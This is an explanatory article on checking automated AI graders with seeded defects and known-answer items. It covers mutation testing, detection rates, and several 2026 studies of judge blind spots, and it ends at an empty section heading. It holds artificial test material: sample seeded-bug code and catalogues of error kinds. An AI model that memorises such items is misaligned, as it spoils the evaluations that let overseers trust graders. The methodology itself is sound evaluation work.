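# Seeded defects and known-answer items for checking automated graders

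## What it means to test a grader with known errors

An automated grader is an AI system, usually a large language model, that judges the work of another AI system. Researchers also call it a judge, a critic or a reviewer. It reads an answer, a program or a record of actions and returns a verdict, which may be a score, an acceptance or rejection, or a list of faults. To test a grader, researchers run it on a batch of known-answer items and compare its verdicts with the correct ones. A known-answer item is any piece of work whose correct verdict someone has established independently of the grader. Some of these items contain seeded defects, which are errors that someone has deliberately put into otherwise sound work, recording what and where they are.

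Developers use graders because people cannot read everything that AI systems now write. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that expert annotation of a few thousand outputs takes substantial effort, while a deployed system can produce that many in seconds. Developers use the graders' verdicts to compare models, to decide which outputs reach a customer, and sometimes to reward a model in training. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the verdicts as the truth or correct roughly for the grader's mistakes, for example by rewording the question and pooling the results.

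### Why a miss leaves no trace

When a grader flags sound work, someone will often check the flagged item and discover the mistake. But nobody has a reason to check flawed work that the grader accepts, and the grader's log can't be used to find it because accepted work all has the same verdict, whether flawed or sound.

Running a grader again may not reveal an error it missed. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. When the researchers gave a judge only the reply, it reported no error in any of three independent runs. The reply was fluent and cautious, and its fault was visible only when compared with the passage. The same judge flagged the error when it was given the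 passages too. The researchers knew that the first three verdicts were wrong only because human annotators had already marked the reply as contradicting its source.

The same thing happens in deployed products. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, but people who read the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Much of the trouble was that the gate responded only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks and did not use the language-model judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. A faultless agent would also have produced a failure rate of zero, but sending a few planted defects through the whole chain would probably have revealed that the judge's scores had no effect on the gate.

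### One answer in three versions

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of the last *n* sensor readings, where *n* is at least 1. If there are fewer than *n* readings the function should average whatever there is, and if there are none it should return `None`. This answer is sound:

```python
def recent_average(readings, n):
    window = readings[-n:]
    if not window:
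        return None
    return sum(window) / len(window)
```

To make a seeded version, a tester changes the end of the last line:

```python
    return sum(window) / n
```

With readings 10 and 20 and *n* set to 3, the original function returns 15 and the seeded one returns 10. The tester records the line, the change, the kind of error (a wrong variable) and the input that exposes it. The original function is called the clean parent of the seeded one. If the tester followed a fixed rule, such as "replace one variable with another available at that point", the rule is called a mutation operator and each altered program it produces is called a mutant.

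Now suppose that a model, given the same request, writes this unprompted:

```python
def recent_average(readings, n):
    if len(readings) < n:
        return None
    return sum(readings[-n:]) / n
```

On the same two readings, this function returns `None`. The code is tidy and would be right for some other request, but the user asked for an average of whatever readings exist. This is a natural error, one that arose in ordinary work. Nobody made it by altering a correct version, so no record of it exists until somebody compares the code with the request or runs it on a short list. (All three functions agree whenever the list is empty or holds at least *n* readings, so a casual trial would pass them all.) Once somebody has established that the function is wrong, it can also serve as a known-answer item. But people have to find natural errors before they can test anything with them, and the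 ones they find may well be the easier ones.

Seeding avoids that search and some of the argument over what counts as an error. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) had two specialists assess each of 428 complaints that AI judges had made about class diagrams, which show the concepts in a software system and the relations between them. The specialists' initial labels matched on only 65% of the complaints. The researchers then took diagrams of reasonable quality and damaged them by rule, for example by deleting a class that the written description requires, so the defects were "known by construction".

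### Where the idea came from

During the Second World War, radar operators became much less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch, according to the research review in MITRE's *The Watching*. Real targets were rare and the screens were dull. This was an important problem for the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), the American air-defence network. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* says the network reached full deployment in 1963, with hundreds of radars and 24 direction centres. Crews trained on simulated attacks, one of which appears in System Development Corporation's *STP* (1961), a film made for the Air Force. False targets on the screen kept operators alert. Because the system had generated these targets, its records could also show what share of them each operator had caught.

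Weinberg (1971), in *The psychology of computer programming*, applied the practice to software under the name "bebugging". Weinberg imagined a system that would insert random errors into a program under test, record their place and nature, and hide the record from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would then give an estimate of the rate at which he was removing unknown ones. Weinberg mainly wanted to cure overconfidence, since the programmer would know for certain that the program contained errors and that somebody else had put them there. Weinberg conceded that planted bugs do not imitate real bugs as well as a simulated radar blip imitates an aircraft.

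In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used the share of planted errors that testers found to estimate, by proportion, how many real errors remained in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, traces the method to wildlife censuses, in which biologists tag some animals, release them, and count how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. The report specifies that the person debugging the program must not know which errors were planted or how many.

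Mutation testing, which *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) helped to found, moved the scrutiny from the programmer to the tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the existing tests on every copy. If any test gives a different result than it did on the original, the tests have "killed" that mutant. A mutant that survives either behaves the same as the original or has a fault that the tests cannot detect. Using such small changes rests on two assumptions. The first is that tests which uncover simple errors also uncover complex ones. The second, as *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) puts it, is that competent programmers write programs close to correct ones. When Delcourt and colleagues damaged their class diagrams, they were doing mutation testing with an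 AI judge in place of the tests.

Laboratories developed known-answer items separately from seeded defects. To check an analyser, a clinical laboratory may test a serum whose cholesterol content a reference body has certified, and compare the reading with the certified value. The serum is ordinary test material with an established answer, and nobody has deliberately introduced a defect into it. Chemists do ask whether it behaves like patients' samples when measured, a property they call commutability.

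### Two rates

Every verdict on an item with a recorded answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Grader flags it | Grader accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is flawed** | caught (*a*) | missed (*b*) |
| **Item is sound** | false alarm (*c*) | rightly accepted (*d*) |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of flawed items that the grader flags, *a* / (*a* + *b*). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, *c* / (*c* + *d*), which equals one minus specificity. Some papers on AI graders swap sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a correct answer as the "positive" case, so its "sensitivity" is the share of sound answers that the judge accepts, and its "specificity" is the sensitivity defined here.

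Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, so adding more sound items to the batch does not by itself change the sensitivity. It can change plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are sound. If 950 of 1,000 answers were sound, a grader that accepted all 1,000 would be right 95% of the time but have a sensitivity of zero.

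Sensitivity can also make a grader look much better than it is, as an experiment on medical agents shows. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started with correct runs, some by AI agents working in a test copy of a health-record system and some written by script. It then made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six AI judges assessed the faulty copies and the originals separately. When the judges received only the task and the agent's final answer, they missed just 11% of the errors in the highest class of potential harm.

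Every error in that class left the final answer unchanged, so the judges saw the same text for a faulty run and its clean parent and could not have detected the error. Their apparently good result came from flagging many runs, including 56% of the correct ones. Ghafouri therefore reports paired discrimination, the flag rate on seeded items minus the flag rate on their clean parents, which was indistinguishable from zero in this condition. When the judges also received the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data returned by the record system, false alarms fell to 8% of correct runs, and paired discrimination on errors that left the answer unchanged rose to 0.80.

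### A grader with 1,000 answers to mark

Take a team that has 1,000 AI-written answers to programming requests and wants a grader to mark each one acceptable or flawed. Nobody is going to read all 1,000. Before relying on the grader, the team collects 150 other answers that it has established to be sound, copies each of them, and seeds one defect in each copy. It uses six error kinds, with 25 copies for each:

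- a wrong variable, as in the altered `recent_average`
- a boundary that is off by one
- a reversed comparison
- a deleted check for unusual input
- a wrong constant
- a call to a library function that does not exist

The grader then marks all 300 items with no indication of which are seeded. The 150 seeded answers fill the top row of the table and their 150 clean parents fill the bottom row. A grader that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 100% and a paired discrimination of zero. One that accepts everything scores zero on all three measures. With 25 items for each kind of defect, the team can also see roughly whether the grader detects reversed comparisons better than wrong constants.

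Even if the grader does well, the team has learned only how often it flags six kinds of error that the team thought of, in places the team chose. The team still needs to know how often the grader will flag errors that the team did not choose and cannot list, in the 1,000 ordinary answers. Cameron (2013) states in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the discovery rate for seeded faults can stand for the overall effectiveness of testing if the seeded faults are representative of actual ones.

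The sensor function shows why that "if" matters. Its altered divisor is one of the six kinds of error the team seeded, but the model's misreading of the request is not. A grader could flag all 25 wrong variables and accept the misreading every time, and the team's table would look the same as it does now. A grader that can spot a wrong divisor might also spot the misreading just as readily. The team needs to find out how far detection of seeded defects predicts detection of natural errors, which is the question of transfer, and what it can conclude about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

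## Making seeded defects

The change that turns a clean parent into a seeded defect can come from a fixed rule, a language model, a person paid to write it, or the record of an error that someone found and fixed. Rules are the cheapest source, but they produce crude errors. A skilled person costs more but can hide an error well.

### Choosing which errors to plant

The team with 1,000 code answers to mark picked its six kinds of error by thinking about what might go wrong. It would do better to start with past failures. Most teams have some record of these in bug reports, answers that users sent back, and programs that failed a test after a reviewer had passed them. Someone writes one line on the cause of each failure, groups the lines by cause and counts each group. Suppose the team does this for 80 old failures and finds that 20 came from misreading the request. None of its six kinds covers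 that, so the team knows to add it as a seventh.

Published seed sets mostly take their kinds of error from existing accounts and checklists. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, drew 22 kinds from published accounts of how language models fail. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, compiled 62 kinds from existing checklists, including one for identifying problematic clinical trials, and then planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the kinds because nobody knows how common each is in real papers. The best single AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100. That figure weights rare and common kinds of error equally, so the rate on real papers could be much higher or lower even if every planted error were realistic.

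Records contain only the errors that somebody found. Litvak suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the share of that type that reviewers catch. For example, if reviewers catch 80% of wrong constants and 10% of missing checks, a log with 40 wrong constants and 5 missing checks means that about 50 of each occurred.

As Litvak concedes, the correction fails for any kind of error that no system catches, and such kinds may well exist. Seven of the 100 planted errors escaped every system, and all were omissions. Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about it. Testers who choose errors only from their logs will probably plant too few omissions, so they should add some on purpose.

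### Fixed rules

For code, a short program can apply a mutation operator. It parses the answer, lists every place where the operator fits, picks one at random, makes the change and saves the position with the old and new text. Some answers have no such place. The sensor function `recent_average`, for example, has no comparison to reverse and no number to alter, so the team needs parent answers that contain comparisons and numbers.

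Suppose a user asks for a function that skips the first few response times in a list as warm-up and returns the percentage of the rest that exceeded a limit, to one decimal place. If nothing is left after the warm-up, it should return `None`. This answer is sound:

```python
def percent_late(times, limit, warmup):
    kept = times[warmup:]
    if not kept:
        return None
    late = sum(1 for t in kept if t > limit)
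    return round(100 * late / len(kept), 1)
```

With times of 900, 100, 300 and 200, a limit of 250 and a warm-up of 1, the function returns 33.3, because one of the three remaining times is over the limit. Each row below shows one change to a fresh copy of the function and the result for the same input.

| Kind of error | Altered code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | `100 * late / len(times)` | 25.0 |
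| Boundary off by one | `times[warmup + 1:]` | 50.0 |
| Reversed comparison | `if t < limit` | 66.7 |
| Deleted check for unusual input | no `if not kept` and no `return None` | 33.3, but the function crashes if the warm-up covers the whole list |
| Wrong constant | `10 * late / len(kept)` | 3.3 |
| Library function that does not exist | `late = statistics.count_above(kept, limit)`, with `import statistics` at the top | crash |

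Once somebody has written the six rules, thousands of seeds cost only computing time. The labels are good too, because the tester can run parent and seed on the same input and see the results differ. (Some changes turn out to be harmless, which is a matter for the next section.)

Rules that swap one symbol are limited because they make only small, local changes. They can't reproduce the error of a model that misreads a request and writes a whole function for the wrong purpose. They also produce errors that a model is unlikely to make, such as multiplying by 10 instead of 100 when writing a percentage function from scratch.

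Defects are harder to seed in prose, since reversing a comparison in a sentence requires understanding the sentence. For scientific papers, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, wrote 33 narrow recipes, such as flipping the sign of a minor term or replacing a sum with a product, and had a language model apply them. A program accepted an edit only if the old text occurred exactly once in the source, the edit changed that text, the citation keys stayed the same and the paper still compiled. These checks establish that the model made the edit, but not that the edit made the paper wrong.

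Planting errors cost much less than running the AI reviewers on the papers. Planting 177 errors in astrophysics papers cost $0.87 in model fees, and reviewing those papers cost $352. Planting 180 errors in machine-learning papers with a different model cost about $40, and reviewing them cost $272.

### Errors written by a language model

A tester can also give a model a looser brief, such as "replace one fact with a similar but wrong one". Doddapaneni and colleagues did this in 2024 for a test set they called FBI, and later studies have borrowed much of their design. They began with 500 prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, answer them at length. They then gave the same model each answer with instructions for one kind of error, and asked for a damaged version and an explanation of the damage. They read a quarter of the results for each kind and reworded the instructions until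 the errors came out as intended. The 22 kinds fell into four groups:

- **Long-form writing:** grammar, spelling, consistency, chronology, coherence, comprehensiveness
- **Facts:** a similar but wrong fact, a wrong name, an added falsehood, a wrong number, a fact turned into its opposite, a deleted fact
- **Following instructions:** doing too little, doing too much, ignoring the format, ignoring the requested order, making a false assumption
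- **Reasoning:** a wrong calculation, a miscopied number, a wrong final answer after correct working, wrong units, a wrong formula

GPT-4 Turbo sometimes made a different error from the one requested, or explained an error that was not in the text. Seventeen graduate students therefore compared the altered answers with the originals and judged whether each deserved a lower score. If an answer had changed without getting worse, they labelled it a quality-preserving change. The researchers added more of these by having another model paraphrase sound answers. The finished set had 2,400 items, of which 1,884 were defective and 516 had quality-preserving changes.

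Graders at the time did badly. When asked only for a score, GPT-4 Turbo failed to mark down 73% of the answers with long-form errors, 71% of those with instruction errors, 67% of those with factual errors and 22% of those with reasoning errors. The results for specific kinds of error are more useful than these averages. GPT-4 Turbo missed 56% of the facts replaced by a similar wrong one but 94% of the deleted facts, which fits what Litvak later found about omissions.

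The quality-preserving changes were useful in a second format, in which the grader also received the clean parent as a reference answer. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to at most 5% of the damaged answers in any group, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmlessly altered ones. It was marking down nearly everything that differed from the reference, so a test made only of defects would have ranked it first.

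Two of the same researchers helped extend the method to graders that judge images. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) made over 4,000 altered items in 40 categories, one of which covers harmless changes. Some items are written answers about a picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the damaged versions of these answers. Others are pictures made from a written prompt. To damage these, Gemini wrote an editing instruction, such as making a shadow point towards the light, and an image model carried it out. Human reviewers then checked every item and rejected errors that were too obvious and edits that had gone wrong.

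Four models from 2026 graded the results. When they scored one item at a time with a plain prompt, their scores did not change for 32–44% of the damaged texts and 46–55% of the damaged pictures. When they used a list of qualities to choose the better of two versions, they missed 12–16% of the damaged texts and 18–26% of the damaged pictures.

Khan and colleagues recommend this second format, but their results for harmless changes are a reason to hesitate. In the same text comparisons, the graders picked the sound version over the damaged one in 84–88% of cases, but they also picked a winner in 78–88% of the harmless pairs, which they should have called ties. They reacted to harmless changes about as often as to real damage, so the low miss rate is weak evidence that they could tell the two apart.

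*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) packages tests of this sort as free software from the research organisation RAND. The user supplies responses, a rubric and a grader. A language model rewrites each response so that it breaks the rubric. It also makes versions that should keep their score: a paraphrase, a longer and a shorter version, and copies with only the spacing or indentation changed. For a rubric with several score levels, the software generates a response for each level and has a second model check that it belongs there. A person can accept, edit or reject each item.

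In a trial with four benchmarks and four graders, layout changes caused more trouble than paraphrases on two of the three benchmarks that included both. The trial used only ten items per test on those benchmarks, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It gives clearer evidence about making seeds. On three benchmarks, reviewers accepted GPT-4o's edits unchanged. On the fourth, which used records of AI agents at work, they had to correct 14 of the 16 records that GPT-4o had tried to make worse, mainly because safety guardrails limited what it would write. They corrected only 2 of the 16 that it had tried to improve.

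Model-written errors have another limit, which human checking can't remove. To write an error on request, a model must in some sense be able to identify it as an error. Many natural errors presumably occur because the model can't do this, so it is least likely to supply those. The risk is greatest when one model does every job, as when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, inserted errors into them and graded them.

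### Errors written by people

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI had contractors insert bugs for CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. They worked as follows:

1. The contractor receives a programming question and ChatGPT's answer to it.
2. The contractor edits the answer to introduce a subtle bug.
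3. The contractor describes the bug in writing, as if he or she had caught it in code review.
4. A critic model reviews the altered code three times.
5. If all three reviews catch the bug, the contractor tries a trickier one. If at least one review misses it, the contractor submits it.

In one example, the user wanted a list of *n* empty lists. ChatGPT had correctly written `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and the contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`. The new list looks the same when printed, but all *n* entries are the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

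OpenAI did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the researchers. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the editing left no obvious trace. Larger models did better at this than small ones, which struggled.

The rule is limited because it measures difficulty with only one critic. If that critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the bug passes the filter with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, while one that it catches 95% of the time passes only 14% of the time. The filter therefore mainly removes bugs that this critic catches reliably.

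Suppose half of the contractors' bugs are wrong variables and half are deleted checks. Critic A catches 95% of the wrong variables and 30% of the deleted checks, and critic B does the reverse, so each catches 62.5% overall. The contractors filter with critic A and replace each rejected bug with another from the same mixture. Deleted checks now make up 87% of the set. Critic A catches 38% of the new set and critic B catches 87%, although they did equally well on the original bugs.

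The standard also changed because OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others had to get past an early CriticGPT. Litvak applied a looser filter of the same type to the psychology errors. The leading models caught the first batch so easily that Litvak started again with subtler errors, many of them deletions.

A filtered set is still useful for checking whether a grader has improved on hard material. But a grader's detection rate on it does not measure sensitivity to bugs in general, and the set is unfair to whichever grader did the filtering. A tester could reduce the problem by filtering with several unrelated graders that are not being tested. It is simpler to keep every seed, easy or hard, and record how often each grader caught it.

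McAleese and colleagues do not give the cost of a bug, but contractors from the same pool took a median of about fifty minutes just to review one answer. They also accept that the inserted bugs are quite different from the errors that language models make naturally. (How CriticGPT did on natural bugs comes later.)

### Errors brought back from the past

A team with a version history can reuse its own past mistakes as seeded defects. It finds a change that fixed a bug, takes the fixed program as the clean parent, and undoes the fix. If the bug has a test, the test will confirm that the bug is back. For AI-written answers, the team may not need to undo anything, since the flawed answer and its correction may both be on file.

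Unlike defects made by the other methods, these errors really happened. Finding them takes the most effort. A single change often fixes a bug and tidies up other code, so somebody has to separate the two, or the seeded version will differ from its parent in ways unrelated to the defect. Old errors can also become less useful, because newer models may no longer make them. If the fix was public, it may have been in the grader's training data.

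The most serious objection to using old errors is that the ones people catch may be the easier ones. Evidence from OpenAI supports this. McAleese and colleagues compared their inserted bugs with natural bugs from ChatGPT answers in which a human rater had pointed out a clear problem. The natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to spot. A grader's score on old errors may therefore be too high.

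### Grading the severity

The detection rate depends on how glaring the seeded errors are, however a tester makes them. Zubeldia and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They planted four kinds of error at three levels, which they called subtle, clear and blatant. They made three altered copies of each paper and put one error of each kind in each copy, so that each kind appeared once at each level. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 357 errors.

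A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but left 0.34 in the body. In a clear one, a computation went from 13 hours to 6 minutes, and the same sentence gave the speed-up as about 200 times, which would make it about 4 minutes. In a blatant one, 40% of a set of models were physically impossible and the "remaining" 75% were acceptable.

Twelve AI reviewers read the papers. Given the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models caught between about 12% and about 60% of the astrophysics errors. The table gives average detection rates by level, excluding two small reviewers that caught almost nothing. Each cell lists the astrophysics rate first, then the machine learning rate.

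| Kind of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 22% | 13% / 31% | 24% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 57% | 59% / 70% | 72% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 55% | 40% / 59% | 59% / 64% |
| General | 54% / 71% | 41% / 45% | 69% / 81% |

An average over the levels can hide large differences between them. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, including all of the blatant ones but only 42% of the subtle ones. A tester could have obtained almost any figure between 42% and 100% for the same model by making the errors more or less subtle.

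In the bottom row of the table, reviewers surprisingly caught fewer of the clear errors than of the subtle ones. The subtle general errors were mistakes like "affect" for "effect", while the clear ones included a claim that rested on "preliminary checks" mentioned nowhere else in the paper. A typo is easy to see and does little harm, but the invented checks are easy to miss and could mislead a reader. It would be better to grade each seed separately for how much harm it would do if nobody noticed it and how hard it is to notice. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their levels are comparable only within one kind of error.

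Defects of the same kind and level can be harder to catch in one subject than in another. Three models with a long, detailed prompt and no access to the cited papers caught 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. This was partly because more of the machine-learning errors were visible to anyone who knew the field (14 of 45, against 4 of 45), but mostly because the models seemed to know that literature better. A reviewer system that always fetched the cited papers caught 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning. So the tester should also note what a grader would need to have read to catch each error.

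The code team can grade its seeds in the same way. In `percent_late`, multiplying by 10 instead of 100 makes every non-zero percentage ten times too small, and anyone who tries the function will notice. Rounding to two decimal places gives 33.33 where the user asked for 33.3, which is easier to miss. Both defects are wrong constants, but if all 25 seeds of that kind are as obvious as the first, the team won't learn whether the grader catches ones like the second. With 25 seeds of each kind, the team can plant eight or nine at each level. That is too few to estimate detection rates precisely, but enough to reveal a grader that catches only the obvious defects.

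### The methods compared

The team will probably need more than one method. Rules can produce all six of its original kinds of defect with almost no effort. To imitate a misread request, it could have a language model answer a slightly different request and have a person check the result. If it has a file of old failures, even twenty of them would show whether the grader does much worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

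| Method | Cost | Certainty that the item is flawed | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Lowest: some hours to write the rules, then almost nothing per seed | High for code, where a test can show the difference; lower for prose | Low: small, local slips |
| Language model | Low: often cents per seed, plus the time of people who check the results | Moderate until a person has checked the item | Moderate: a wide range, but only errors the model can write on request |
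| Paid people | Highest: skilled labour for every seed | High: the author explains each error, though a second check still helps | Moderate: subtle, but unlike the errors that models make |
| Old errors brought back | Moderate: mostly the search through records | High: somebody has already diagnosed the error | Highest, but biased towards errors that people can find |

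## Making sure the recorded answer is right

When the grader accepts one of the team's 150 seeded answers, the team counts it as a miss. But the grader may be right and the team's record wrong. The change may have been harmless, the original answer, assumed to be clean, may already have had a fault that makes the result hard to interpret, or the item may have broken in an unintended way.

### Changes that do no harm

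This function returns the largest of a list of whole numbers:

```python
def largest(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values[1:]:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

A rule that alters comparisons might turn `>` into `>=` in a function that returns the largest number in a list. The function would then also replace `best` with a number equal to it, which doesn't change the result. Testers call this an equivalent mutant because it behaves the same as the original for every input. If the function returned the position of the largest number, the same edit would change the result when several numbers tie for largest, because the function would return the last position instead of the first. So knowing which rule produced a mutant isn't enough to tell whether the mutant is defective.

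No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite studies in which 4–39% of mutants were equivalent to the original program. People misjudge about 20% of mutants, according to *Cerebro* (2021). *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites one study in which people took 15 minutes to judge each mutant. At that pace, checking the team's 150 seeds would take a full working week.

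Language models also produce harmless changes when asked to write bugs. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that used a model to write privacy bugs into the code of Meta's apps. Of the 9,095 altered versions that still built and passed the existing tests, 25% were identical to the original. The researchers also examined 381 altered versions by hand and found that 36% behaved the same as the original. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, such as a note that it was skipping a check to introduce a bug. These rates are probably higher than among all model-written bugs, since the existing tests had already removed many real ones. A second model, asked to spot the harmless versions, found fewer than half of them. When the researchers first stripped out comments and discarded exact copies, the combined procedure found 96%.

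The team can avoid the general problem, because each seed needs only one input that exposes the defect. The user's request must cover that input. The user of `recent_average` promised that *n* would be at least 1, so a change that shows only when *n* is 0 is not a defect. If the team can't find an exposing input, it should drop the seed. This will exclude some real defects, which will tend to be obscure.

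Prose can't be tested this way. In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini damage the descriptions of programming tasks, for example by deleting one requirement. Three researchers independently checked 100 of the 6,573 damaged descriptions and settled disagreements by majority. They found that 97% had the kind of damage requested and 86% read like something a user might write. With 100 items checked, the true share without the requested damage could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

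An edit may also be made as intended and still not create a defect. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, deleting a requirement lowered ten models' solve rates by 8 to 15 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the largest drop was 4 points, and some models did slightly better. Akli and colleagues attribute this to the sample inputs and outputs in those problems, which often still convey the deleted requirement. It would be reasonable for a grader to accept such a description as complete.

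### Parents that were already flawed

Akli and colleagues also trained a small model to recognise the damage and ran it on 456 of the original descriptions, and it flagged 83. Three researchers reviewed the 33 that came from MBPP, a set of very short tasks, and agreed that 24 lacked a necessary detail. So at least 12% of the 197 MBPP descriptions in the sample were flawed before anyone altered them.

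If the parent item already has a flaw and the grader flags it, the tester wrongly records a false alarm. If the grader also flags the seeded copy, the tester records a catch, though the grader may have noticed only the original flaw. Paired discrimination cancels these two results, but the tester then can't tell from the pair whether the grader noticed the planted defect.

A team can easily accept such a parent by mistake. If it had tested the misread version of `recent_average` only on long lists, it would have thought the code was clean.

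Careful checking can eliminate much of the material. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, offer five collections of worked solutions, some sound and some with errors that experts have located or described. An earlier and longer version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), explains how they made the collections. For one, they started with 187 questions in mathematics, science and finance that had expert-written solutions. They had GPT-4 insert errors into the solutions, read every result, and kept 95 questions. Among the rest, some original solutions contained mistakes or were too brief to verify, and some inserted errors were unreasonable. In four of the 95, the flawed solution still reached the right final answer, so checking only final answers would have missed the error.

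### A false gap between two languages

An item can also break while a program is producing it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, in a test of how well AI judges choose between a true answer and an invented one in Turkish and English. The English pairs came from a public test set. For Turkish, a DeepSeek model read the opening of an encyclopedia article and wrote both answers. One judge, GLM-5.2, had a selection accuracy of 96% in English and 64% in Turkish.

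This 32-point gap looked real. It had first appeared with 50 Turkish items, and with 500 the 95% confidence interval for the judge's score ran from 60% to 68%. The other two judges scored 99% and 85%, which matched the order of the three models' general competence in Turkish. An earlier GLM model had trained mostly on Chinese and English text, which suggested a plausible cause.

Ballı then ran a controlled test with the same judge and task, but had Gemini write the Turkish answers. GLM scored 100% on Gemini's items and 61% on DeepSeek's. Ballı took this to mean that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing, and planned to make that the paper's main finding.

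Ballı only then read twenty of the DeepSeek items, and none contained a proper false answer. In the whole set, 81% of the false answers began with a broken-off pleasantry, such as the Turkish for "Of course". Another 12% repeated the true answer word for word, so no judge could have chosen correctly. The rest were other fragments.

The cause was a single setting that limited replies to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is enough for a judge that replies "A" or "B", but the limit also applied when DeepSeek was writing the answers. Gemini's answers came through separate code without that limit. Ballı gave the writing step its own limit of 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out the pleasantries. The share of usable items rose from 0% to 98.8%, the average false answer grew from 2 words to 20, and GLM's score on DeepSeek's items rose from 61% to 100%.

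The larger sample and the controlled test had correctly confirmed that GLM did worse on these items, but they could not show that the items were broken. The fault also distorted a real preference. As a judge, DeepSeek chose the version with a bullet point in front of it less than half the time when answers were one or two words long, but 81% of the time when they were 16 words or more.

### What comparing strings can establish

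Ballı attributes the late discovery to the test oracle problem. In software testing, an oracle is a mechanical way of deciding whether an output is correct, and many systems have no easy way to do this. A seed made by a rule has a partial oracle, because the tester can apply the recorded rule to the parent again and compare the result with the stored seed, character by character. For example, if the rule was to change 100 to 10 in a certain line, only one text can be right.

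Ballı had a script change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but made it silently skip 20 of them. Comparing the output with the originals identified all 20 skipped sentences and no others. When a model writes the error, there is no single correct text to compare it with, because many different wrong answers would be acceptable. A program also can't reliably distinguish a complete short answer from one that ended too soon.

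Ballı slightly overstates the contrast. The harmless change from `>` to `>=` would pass a string comparison. Simple checks can also catch some faults in model-written items. Comparing the true and false answers would have found the 12% that were identical, and a word count would have shown that DeepSeek's false answers averaged 2 words and Gemini's about 45.

A team testing a grader should also compare the complete prompts that the grader receives for the parent and the seed, because a change to the question may not reach the grader. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) altered the layout of questions in two safety benchmarks. A check on one part of their program showed that only 0.2% of the alterations in one benchmark and 1.8% in the other had left the question unchanged. But they found that the scoring code built its own copy of each question and ignored the alteration, so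 the model always received the original text.

For model-written items, Ballı proposes a short protocol to carry out before calculating any statistics. The tester repeats it for every combination of writer, language and prompt:

1. Read 15 to 20 items in full.
2. Report the average length of the generated text.
3. Report how many false answers are identical to the true one, and how many are fragments or begin with a pleasantry.
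4. If more than single digits per cent are broken, repair the process or leave that combination out.

The number to read comes from a formula. If a share *p* of the items is broken, the chance that *n* random items include at least one broken one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make that chance at least *C*, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a 99% chance of finding at least one broken item, a reader needs to check 13 items if 30% are broken, 44 if 10% are, and 228 if 2% are. So reading 20 items is enough to reveal a process that has failed badly, but not to show that nearly all the labels are right. The code team has only 150 seeds, so it should read them all.

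### Certifying known-answer items

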